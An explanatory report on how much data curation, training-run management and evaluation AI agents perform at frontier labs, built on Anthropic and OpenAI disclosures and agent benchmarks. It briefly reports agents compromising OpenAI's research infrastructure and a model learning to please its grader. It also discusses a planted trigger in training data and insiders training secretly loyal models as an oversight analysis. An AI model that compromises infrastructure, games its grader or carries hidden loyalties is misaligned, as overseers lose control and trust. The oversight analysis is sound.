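# How far AI agents already perform data curation, run launching and evaluation at frontier labs

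## The steps of training a model, and what it means for an agent to do one

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current ability; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their main products are large language models, neural networks that produce text and computer code one small piece at a time. The training pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns data and computing power into such a model. For most of the field's history, specialised teams of people did nearly all of this work. The labs now give a growing share of it to AI agents, which are language models that run code and use tools. The size of that share depends on the step and on what counts as an agent "doing" it.

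### From raw data to a released model

The first step is data curation, which means collecting, filtering, mixing and generating the material a model will learn from. The raw input is web pages, code, books and licensed archives. Engineers remove menus, advertising, duplicates and bad pages, and decide the proportions of the mix, such as how much code to include relative to prose. They also generate synthetic data, which is text produced by existing models to train new ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as increasingly important. The output is a dataset of tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate.

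Pretraining turns the dataset into a base model. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The aim is to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the network gave to the true next token. The loss would be about 0.69 if the network always gave the true token a probability of one half, and about 2.3 if it always gave it one tenth.

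A training run carries out this process once on a cluster of chips, with a fixed configuration, and a large run can last for weeks. Researchers test settings on small models first. During the run, engineers watch the loss, deal with failed chips and restart from the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) when something breaks. Run launching means all of this work, from configuring and starting a run to watching, repairing and restarting it. Chan and colleagues point out that large runs are particularly hard to monitor, because engineers rely on rules of thumb and have to intervene while the run is under way.

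A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into a model that follows instructions and completes tasks. This requires example conversations and, for reinforcement learning, environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic grader. The model attempts each task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People write the examples, build the environments and check for models that have learned to score well without doing the tasks properly.

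Evaluation means testing a model's abilities and behaviour and interpreting the results. The inputs are a checkpoint, a set of test tasks and the code that runs the checkpoint on them. The outputs are scores and a judgement of what they mean. The judgement is often the harder part, because a low score can come from a weak model, a broken grader or too short a time limit, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out which.

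The next step is to decide whether a method that worked on a small model deserves a large run, which ties up chips that other projects could use, and whether a finished model is good and safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a disclosure about agents in the company's own research, reports that people there still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

In practice the order is less tidy. OpenAI describes a cycle in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the ideas that worked into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others, so an agent that speeds up one step may only move the delay to another.

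### What an agent is

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by running code and using tools. A surrounding program gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor and access to the cluster. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes another command. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it.

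Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rough chronology of how the company's staff came to use agents. From 2023 they copied short snippets from chatbots into their editors. From 2025 they used coding agents to write and edit whole files. Today's agents run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In one incident, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

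A lot of the AI in the pipeline is not agentic. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes the massive use of language models as judges that filter training data and grade solutions. Such a judge reads an item and returns a verdict, like a spam filter. Somebody has to build it and add it to the pipeline, and an agent can take over that work.

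Toner and colleagues also report that an employee of a frontier lab was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. It is unclear from the anecdote whether he specified each family of tasks and checked the graders, or simply asked for a thousand environments and accepted the results. The second would be a much greater degree of automation.

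### Degrees of delegation

The most widely used remedy for this ambiguity is a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of a task current AI automates, published by the research group Epoch AI in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The table below applies the scale to an invented case, an engineer responsible for a training run overnight.

| Rating | What the AI contributes | The overnight run |
|---|---|---|
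| 0, not used | Nothing | The engineer watches the loss herself |
| 1, marginal | Occasional convenience | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2, assists | A real speed-up on parts of the task; she drives and reviews everything | A model writes her alert script |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | She points an agent at each fault; it reads the logs and drafts a fix, and she decides what to do |
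| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a broad request | She asks an agent to keep the run healthy until morning, then supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | She goes to bed |

"Agents watch our training runs" could describe anything from the third row down. Claims about whole companies can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic applied this scale to its own research and development, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, and did none of it autonomously. "Claude does Anthropic's AI research" could therefore refer to any of these three figures, depending on whether "does" means collaborates on, leads or carries out autonomously.

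The rating also depends on how large a task is being rated. Suppose an agent leads three tasks: writing a script that removes duplicate pages, running it, and plotting what it removed. Each task would be rated 4. But if a person chose the tasks and combined the results, data curation as a whole is perhaps a 3. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A lab can require approval for every step a very able agent takes, or leave a mediocre one unattended, so a high degree of delegation is weak evidence of skill unless one also knows how the work turned out.

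### Epoch AI's six phases

The scale belongs to a larger taxonomy. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by their tasks, and economists use it to track automation. It is too coarse for AI labs: the first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could be nearly anything. Epoch AI broke the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty narrower tasks, under six headings that OpenAI has since used to classify what its own agents do:

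- *Decide*: what to work on, what to continue, and where to put resources.
- *Design*: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- *Build*: code and datasets.
- *Run*: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
- *Analyze*: experiments, models, deployments and other groups' work.
- *Communicate*: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

These phases apply across the training pipeline. Epoch AI considered sorting tasks by training stage but decided against it because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would appear in every stage and others would fit in none. It split tasks further wherever AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. This makes its list more useful for tracking agents than older breakdowns, such as the one Toner and colleagues cite, in which research scientists form hypotheses and design experiments while engineers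 run and analyse them.

Data curation is mostly Build, since it produces a dataset, but choosing the mixture belongs to Design, and also to Decide when the choice commits the lab to a large run. Run launching is mostly Run, which Epoch AI divides into monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping the public service reliable; only the last of these falls outside run launching. Writing the configuration is Build. Evaluation is spread across more stages than the other two jobs. Designing a test is Design, building it is Build, executing it is Run (Epoch AI's own example of an input to Run is a benchmark with its supporting code) and interpreting the results is Analyze. An agent can therefore do most of the work in all three jobs while doing very little of Decide.

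Epoch AI acknowledges that a list of tasks based on human workflows may become outdated. Future systems might make progress in ways very different from current research, and agents may not need to do some of the listed tasks, such as writing a memo of key takeaways.

### Why the number of people matters

In a small, hypothetical post-training project, a lab wants an existing model to get better at turning plain questions ("which invoices are unpaid?") into database queries. A data engineer assembles 40,000 pairs of questions and correct queries. Another specialist builds the grader, which runs the model's query on a test database and compares the result with the right answer. A training engineer configures the run, launches it, and restarts it when a chip fails on the second night. An evaluation researcher tests the new model on questions that were not in the training data, finds that it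 is bad at dates, and asks the data engineer for more examples. Three weeks after the project began, the project lead reads the results and recommends including the data in the next large run.

One person with agents could do the same project. She writes a page of instructions, and the agents assemble the pairs, write the grader, launch and repair the run, test the model and notice the trouble with dates. She overrules them once, reads a summary and makes the same recommendation after four days. For this project she is a single operator, someone who directs agents through every step without needing other staff to do the work.

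Suppose she wants the model to leave out one company's invoices whenever a certain phrase appears in the question. In the team of five, the data engineer could slip in 300 doctored pairs, but the grader's author would probably wonder why 300 "correct" queries return incomplete results. The training engineer might find the pairs while debugging, and the evaluation researcher might happen to notice the behaviour. She risks being caught by these people because she needs their labour, although none of them was hired to monitor her. Working alone, she can tell the agents that the odd pairs are intentional. An agent might object, but that helps only if its training makes it likely to object and somebody else reads the objection.

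Auditors call the deliberate version of this protection separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive process among several people so that none of them can complete it alone. Much of the protection in a research lab is accidental, however, and can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. OpenAI reports that several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and that one stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell. OpenAI reasonably counts this as relief from a bottleneck, but each visit also gave a second person a chance to look at what the first was running. An employee quoted by Anthropic says the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other created "a little mutual awareness", and that Claude replaces those favours because it is faster.

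Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could remove a check on people who seize power. Such people have always needed the cooperation of others, especially soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that can do those jobs make that cooperation unnecessary. The same reasoning applies inside a lab. Once AI can replace most of the research staff, a few insiders could train models to be secretly loyal to them, with hardly anyone left to notice or object. Those models could pass the loyalty on to the successors they help build. Chan and colleagues make a milder version of the argument, in which a radically smaller research staff leaves decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people with limited checks on them.

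A lab that needs fewer people to do the work can still require as many people to authorise it, by keeping access rights and approvals divided. If an agent acts with its user's permissions, an agent working for the data engineer cannot edit the evaluation. A lab can also require a colleague's signature before any large run or release, however little labour went into it. How labs handle such approvals in practice is a separate question. Agents may even make checking easier, because they leave extensive logs, as Chan and colleagues observe, and a company can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept for themselves.

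This reply seems right about formal controls, and it means that replacing staff does not by itself produce a single operator who can misuse the pipeline unseen. But access rights constrain ordinary employees better than they constrain the executives who can rewrite them, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about insiders at the top. Approval is also a weaker check the less the approver understands what she is signing. The grader's author would have questioned the 300 doctored pairs because he had spent a week with the data. Chan and colleagues expect researchers to lose this kind of knowledge as they do less of the work by hand, and they found little data on how often errors introduced by AI already get past human review.

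## How much of the research work agents do at the leading labs

Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements in 2026 of how much AI agents contribute to their research. Anthropic mostly gives shares, such as the fraction of its code that Claude writes and the fraction of its research and development that Claude leads. OpenAI mostly gives quantities, such as how long its agents run and what that would cost a customer, along with the kinds of work they do. These differences make the two companies hard to compare. Either company's figures are also easy to misread without knowing exactly what was measured, such as what a 90% share is a share of.

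### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

The simplest measure is how much of the code merged into a company's shared codebase was written by AI. At Anthropic, Claude's share was in the low single digits, in percent, before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 it was more than 80%, as Anthropic reported the following month in *When AI builds itself*.

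The total also grew. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. (Elsewhere in the same report Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025. Output was already rising in 2025, so the two baselines should give somewhat different multiples.)

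People at Anthropic probably write much less than the 20% of merged code that isn't credited to Claude. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, with 80% credited to Claude. The other 160 lines are more than she merged in total before. She is probably not typing more than she used to; one Anthropic employee says they haven't written any code themselves for about five months. More likely, many of the 160 lines are not hers either. Anthropic acknowledges that its attribution system has gaps and that the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated files.

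This doesn't mean that Claude does 80% of the work, because a line count gives the same weight to a line of routine configuration as to a line that changes how the model learns. Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. According to a guess in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. Somebody did at least think the merged code was worth keeping, but that check is under strain. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

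Code output has also risen sharply outside Anthropic. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. The output of useful software probably hasn't grown fourteenfold.

Some of the new code is valuable work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it. The project raised Claude's share of the code without replacing any colleague's work, which shows that this share can rise while a lab needs as many staff as before. In principle, Claude could write all of a lab's code and the lab could still need all its engineers to decide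 what the code should do.

### The share of research and development that Claude leads

Anthropic tried to measure the work itself in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements, and that it did so days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown.

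The figures for AI's contribution use Epoch AI's scale, on which "collaborates" is level 3 and "leads" is level 4. The share of the work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, when it at least collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic also put the number of agents at work at around 30,000. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the company counts subagents because, as Wheatley notes, one agent may delegate dozens of separate tasks to others.

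Turning ratings into a percentage requires deciding how much each task counts. Anthropic appears to weight tasks by human working time, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. A hypothetical team with 100 hours of work illustrates how such an index works.

| Task | Hours for a person | Claude's role |
|---|---|---|
| Write a script that removes duplicate pages | 10 | Leads |
| Watch a training run and restart it after faults | 16 | Leads |
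| Build a new evaluation | 30 | Collaborates |
| Find out why training has slowed down | 24 | Collaborates |
| Analyse a batch of experiments | 12 | Collaborates |
| Decide which experiment gets the cluster next | 8 | Assists |

Claude leads the work in 26 of the 100 hours and collaborates in another 66, so it at least collaborates in 92. Anthropic's own 90% figure must likewise include the 26%, because otherwise the two would add up to more than 100%. In August, then, Claude collaborated without leading on roughly 65% of the work, and people did the remaining tenth or so with less help or none.

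The weights make a large difference. If every task in the table counted equally, Claude would lead two of the six (33%) and at least collaborate on five (83%).

"Human working time" could mean the hours that people would need without AI, as in the table, or the hours they actually spend now. Suppose that people now spend a tenth of the old time on tasks Claude leads, half the old time on tasks where Claude collaborates, and the same time as before on the decision about the cluster. The team's 100 hours shrink to 43.6, of which the led tasks take up 2.6. The share of work that Claude "leads" falls from 26% to 6%, although Claude is doing exactly what it did before. An index built on current hours would understate automation by more as automation advanced. OpenAI describes the same effect, reporting that the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

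An index that counts the hours a person would have needed has the opposite problem. It would count the 800 fixes as four years of labour, or 48 engineer-months in a single month. Enough projects like this could raise the share of work Claude leads even if everyone at the company kept doing the same jobs.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how much Claude's contribution grew, because the index counts only tasks above a threshold. Suppose that Claude did 60% of every task in February and 70% in August, and that raters call anything above two thirds "leading". The share of tasks it leads would go from zero to 100%, although its contribution had grown by only a sixth. Nothing so extreme happened at Anthropic, but many tasks could have been just below the threshold in February and crossed it at about the same time. The growth is probably real, but the trend can't reliably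 predict when Claude will lead every task, since the remaining tasks may be much further from the threshold.

Anthropic separates leading from collaborating because of the risk, as Wheatley describes it, that AI will start to make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The scale captures this risk only partly, because Claude can lead the writing of a deduplication script without deciding anything that matters outside the data team. How worrying an increase in led work is depends on the kind of work, so it would help to see the 26% broken down that way.

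### How 90%, 80% and 26% can all be true

Press coverage of the June report gave different figures for the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. The Decoder put it at over 90%, while The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Both figures have a basis in the report. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, while the figure of more than 80% covers only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude. Three months later, Campbell (2026) published *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That figure is a share of R&D work led, not code written, so comparing the headlines alone could wrongly suggest that Claude's role had shrunk sharply over the summer.

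There are also two different figures of about 90%, one for code and one for research and development as a whole.

| Anthropic's figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more (leaders' estimate) | Lines that Claude wrote | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| More than 80% (May 2026) | Lines traceable to Claude | Code merged into the codebase |
| More than 90% (August 2026) | Work on which Claude at least collaborated | All AI research and development |
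| 26% (August 2026) | Work that Claude led | All AI research and development |

One engineer's week could produce similar numbers. Suppose she and Claude write 1,000 lines of code, 600 for experiments she will throw away and 400 that are merged into the codebase. Claude wrote all the experimental code, and the company can trace 330 of the merged lines to it. Claude's share is then 93% of all the code and about 83% of the merged code. If she directed it closely throughout, it collaborated on 100% of her tasks and led none.

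The share of work that AI leads is the most useful of these measures for estimating how many people a training pipeline needs. At level 3, a person must still understand the task well enough to direct each part of it, and a single operator could hardly do this for data, training and evaluation at once, however fast the agents worked. At level 4, the operator only makes broad requests and supervises, which is closer to what a manager does. But one person can supervise only so much, and 26% is an average over the whole company. It could include nearly all of the work of watching training runs and almost none of the work of designing evaluations.

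### Spending and running time at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures cover its research organisation, where it counts everyone as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 a day of computing for agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Both figures are at API prices, which are what an outside developer would pay to run the same models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day by November.

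These figures are based on the prices customers pay, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower because it runs its own models. A price cut would also lower the figures even if usage stayed the same. But price is a better unit than a token count because it gives more weight to output from larger and more expensive models. Over a working year of 250 days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million.

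In a group of 100 researchers with the same spending distribution, the 50 lightest users would together spend at most about $30,000 a day, while the ten heaviest would spend at least $70,000. Most of the agent activity at OpenAI therefore probably comes from a minority of staff. This minority is a better guide to how much of a pipeline one person could direct, since the median researcher may be held back by habit or by a job that gives agents little to do.

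The measure that attracted the most attention compares agents' running time with human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or 24.8 hours of agent time per person per day. This is about one agent running around the clock for each member of the organisation. Because spending is so uneven, running time probably is too, with many people well below this average and a few running many agents.

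Running time doesn't measure how much work gets done, so the figure doesn't show that agents now do three quarters of the research. An agent that checks a log every ten minutes overnight adds as much running time as one that spends the night writing a grader. Five agents that try to fix the same bug add five times as much as one, even if none of them succeeds. Agents often fail. In Udinmwen's account of OpenAI's November results, they completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. In other cases an agent does far more in an hour than a person would. In the debugging incident at Anthropic, Claude did two or three days of work in two hours, which would count as a quarter of an agent-workday.

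Mid-August was also an unusual time for a snapshot. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training and then restored it with significant new restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reworked their procedures. Agents may have run less than usual because there was less training to look after, or more because there was so much to repair.

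OpenAI published a follow-up in November 2026, and a figure of 5.7 agent-workdays from those results now circulates beside the earlier 3.1. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, so they don't establish that agent work nearly doubled in three months. The September figure is a ratio of hours, but the November report also compares agent usage with the cost of human labour, which gives a ratio of money. For example, a researcher who costs the company $2,400 a day and whose agents run for 24.8 hours on $600 of computing has a ratio of 3.1 by time and 0.25 by cost. The coverage may have changed too. OpenAI said in September that its metrics captured most but not all agent use because the tools were changing so quickly, and a more complete count would raise the ratio even if agent use stayed the same.

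If the measure is the same, growth has slowed. The ratio at least tripled in about two and a half months, from below 1 before June to 3.1 in mid-August. The later change, from 3.1 to 5.7, is less than a doubling over a slightly longer period.

Earlier growth was faster still. OpenAI has separately reported on staff use of Codex, its coding agent, measured by how much text and code it generated. For active users in the research department, median use was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. Use rose 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Usage doubled every month, according to an estimate attributed to Epoch AI. That would be a 128-fold increase over the same seven months, which seems somewhat too high for this period, though not absurdly so. Much of the growth must have come from people who had barely used agents before,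 and growth from that source can't be repeated.

OpenAI also tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at the same time, and the number is rising. The count is based on each user's daily peak and includes subagents that the user's own agents started. Some of these researchers surely manage several projects at once, but the count also includes anyone who makes a single request that an agent splits into four parts.

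### What the agents spend their tokens on

To see which jobs its coding agents were doing, OpenAI sorted the tokens they used by type of activity, following Epoch AI's six phases. In January 2026, most of the tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents generated.

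Agents thus seem to have moved from writing the software that trains models towards operating it. Monitoring is central to run launching, and researchers used to get technical help from colleagues when an experiment broke. Agents can do both jobs unattended for a long time, which probably explains part of the increase in running time.

The small share of tokens that goes to planning may understate agents' influence on decisions, because a decision takes few tokens to state. An agent might read 50,000 tokens of logs and write 3,000 tokens of analysis, then recommend in a dozen words that the team abandon an experiment. Almost all of its tokens would count as analysis, even if the researcher simply followed the recommendation. Token counts can show that agents do a great deal of monitoring, but they are a poor measure of agents' influence on decisions. OpenAI's statement that people still set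 priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue is more direct evidence, though it is only the company's own account.

The number of experiments has grown along with token use. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the computing power available to researchers also grew a lot over this period, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

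OpenAI announced, based on its measurements, that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On Epoch AI's scale this would be somewhere between collaborating and leading, depending on how much direction the intern needs. The definition does not require the system to turn vague aims into well-defined tasks, which is a large part of senior researchers' work.

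### Who publishes figures, and who checks them

Nearly all of these numbers come from two companies measuring themselves. Toner and colleagues found that information about the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies, and that the existing evidence was not enough to measure or forecast this automation. The 2026 disclosures are a clear improvement, and Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September account unusually detailed. But the disclosures are still voluntary, and each company chose what to count and when to publish. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to track their progress publicly.

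Both companies also have reasons to prefer high figures. They sell the agents whose work they measure, and OpenAI repeated the ratio of 3.1 in an article about what more capable models let its customers afford to do. Anthropic published its index in support of a call to slow down, and a high figure makes that call more urgent and Claude look more useful. Choices about definitions, such as where collaborating ends and leading begins, therefore deserve an outside check. These incentives don't show that either company has inflated its figures. Anthropic's code figure is deliberately conservative, and both reports warn readers against some of the more exciting interpretations.

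Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor these metrics among other things. An early case shows the limits of such access. METR, which evaluates AI models, was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That concern is sensible for a company that wants the field to slow down, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the reasoning.

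These figures can't be applied to Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs. How quickly researchers adopt agents depends on the models they have, the computing power they can spare and the permissions their employer grants, which all differ between companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", which doesn't show how much agents do there today. A percentage of AI-written code from one of these labs would also be inconclusive unless the lab said whether it counted merged lines or everything its models generated.

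Computing power may be easier to compare between labs. Anthropic reports how it allocates its own and argues, in a passage Wheatley quotes, that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An outside inspector could check how many chips a lab devotes to running agents for its own researchers without having to judge who led which task, but would still have to ask the researchers what they gained from the agents.

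## Choosing, cleaning and generating training data

Researchers had automated many individual steps of data curation before coding agents arrived. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) list existing methods for pruning datasets, removing duplicates, remixing sources, and rewriting or generating examples. They argue that people still had to decide which method to use, how to adapt it and when to change it after a disappointing test result. The table separates the fixed role a model plays at each step from the decisions an agent could take over.

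| Step | A model in a fixed role | What an agent could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Labels crawled pages by language or subject | Which sites, archives and code repositories to use |
| Filtering | Scores every page, so that a script can drop the low scorers | What makes a page bad, and where to put the cut-off |
| Removing duplicates | Measures how similar two pages are | How similar is too similar |
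| Setting the mixture | Sorts pages by topic | How much code, mathematics and prose to include |
| Writing synthetic examples | Answers the same kind of prompt thousands of times | What the examples should teach, and which to throw away |
| Building tasks and graders | Scores answers against a written rubric | Which tasks to set, how hard to make them and what to reward |

Suppose a classifier scores web pages from 0 to 1 and a script drops everything below 0.7. The classifier scores every page the same way. An agent could read fifty of the rejected pages, notice that many are forum threads in which people debug each other's code, and add an exception for them.

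There is much less evidence about data collection than about the later steps. Researchers usually give the agents they test a finished pool of data or some seed examples, so the tests don't cover crawling or licensing.

### Selecting from a fixed pool

An agent that curates data works in a loop. It reads samples, proposes a rule, writes a script that builds a dataset by that rule, trains a small model on it, reads the test score and revises the rule. Kang and colleagues built the Curation-Bench benchmark around this loop. In its main task, an agent picks 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. The benchmark fixes the model, the training recipe and the eight tests, so the agent can improve the score only by choosing better data. An automatic check rejects any dataset that contains test questions. Each session allows ten attempts, and the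 best one counts.

| Training data | Average score on the eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples (mean of ten draws) | 31.9 |
| 10,000 random examples (best of ten draws) | 32.5 |
| 10,000 chosen by an agent using Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| 10,000 chosen by Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by ICONS, a published method | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS, a published method | 33.6 |
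| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| 100,000 random examples | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

Claude Code did as well with 10,000 examples as random selection did with 100,000. It beat the best of ten random draws by 1.2 points, which is the fairest comparison because the agent also had ten tries at the same tests. The agent did no better than LESS, a method that estimates how much each example would help on the target tests and uses about as much computing power as ten agent attempts.

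The agent's main advantage is that nobody had to choose the method. Published methods often fail outside the setting they were designed for. For example, D4, which removes near-duplicates from pretraining data, scored 32.0 on this task, almost the same as random selection. The same kind of agent also did well at choosing image–caption pairs to pretrain a small model. It scored 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the best fixed filter, which keeps the 30% of pairs that an existing model rates highest.

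The agents ran the loop very reliably, and their own errors crashed fewer than ten of more than 500 attempts. They were much less impressive as researchers. In one session, Claude Code sensibly began by balancing the sources of the images, but then spent most of the remaining attempts adjusting the shares, taking 2,500 examples from one source, then 3,000, then 2,000. Its three best attempts scored 33.63, 33.70 and 33.74. Random draws vary by more than the gaps between these scores, so the agent was probably responding to noise some of the time. Its notes often gave reasons like "increase diversity", which Kang and colleagues call "vibe optimization".

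Giving Claude Code a list of other strategies made it try new kinds of rule more often (43% of attempts, up from 27%) but didn't raise its best score. Requiring it to adapt a published method at every attempt raised the average to 34.0 and produced a best score of 34.9, higher than ICONS achieved with 100,000 examples. The best-scoring rule chose examples that were hard for the model, then dropped the very hardest, which were likely to be garbled. But requiring the agent to cite evidence before every change lowered the average to 32.9, even though its reasoning looked better. People wrote both sets of requirements and needed an experiment to find out which one helped.

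### Writing new examples

Generating data gives an agent more freedom than selecting it, and more ways to do harm. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, asked four agents to write training data for a base model with 35 billion parameters. The agents could diagnose the model's weaknesses, build examples, train on them and try again, within 16 hours and a $500 training budget. As in Curation-Bench, they couldn't touch the training code or the tests. (PostTrainBench, by contrast, gives agents control of the whole post-training process.)

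| Test | Base model | Weakest agent's result | Strongest agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 12% | 33% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 5% | 22% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30% | 33% | 53% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 1% | 6% | 20% |

The trained model beat the base model in 20 of the 24 combinations of agent and test. In the other four, training on the agent's data made the model worse. A different agent did best on each of the three software tests.

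The results are weaker evidence that agents learn from feedback. Meng and colleagues report that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 searches, or 58%. But the typical search had four or five valid attempts, and with that many, an agent that ignored feedback would beat its first attempt about three quarters of the time by luck if each attempt was equally likely to be the best. They also found that 18 of the 23 searches that continued past their best score ended on a worse attempt. This is not strong evidence against learning, because a search that continues past its best score cannot end on a better one.

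In some individual searches, the agent does seem to learn. In eight successive attempts on the mathematics test, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 produced data that lowered the model's score from 30% without training to below 15%. The score then jumped to 55%, which is hard to attribute to luck. Reasoning effort also seems to matter. When Meng and colleagues increased it for the same agent on SWE-bench Verified, the agent built a dataset three times as large and its final score rose from 35% to 52%, although this was a single run.

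All four agents could use Claude Opus 4.8 to write the worked solutions, and Opus 4.8 is far stronger than the model being trained. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from copying a better model, which isn't an option for a frontier lab trying to improve its best model.

### Setting tasks and building graders

Reinforcement learning needs tasks of the right difficulty. If the model always succeeds or always fails, its attempts all get about the same score and the training program has nothing to reinforce. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project, describes an agent that adjusts the difficulty by trial and error. The agent has one model write a question and a grading rubric based on a computer science paper. A small model and a large model then answer the question, and a judge scores both. The agent accepts the question only if the large model averages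 at least 0.65, the small one scores below 0.5 and the gap is at least 0.2. Otherwise it explains what went wrong and asks for another question.

Each accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. In 80% of the failed rounds the question was too easy, often because it asked for a general summary of the paper. The two models scored almost the same on questions from ordinary prompting (0.68 and 0.70), but far apart on the accepted ones (0.46 and 0.77). Training on the accepted questions raised the small model's score on a new set of these harder questions from 0.37 to 0.63, while training on the ordinary questions raised it to 0.50. The same model, Kimi K2.6, wrote the questions, graded the answers during training and graded the final test, so the small model may partly have learned to give answers that Kimi grades highly.

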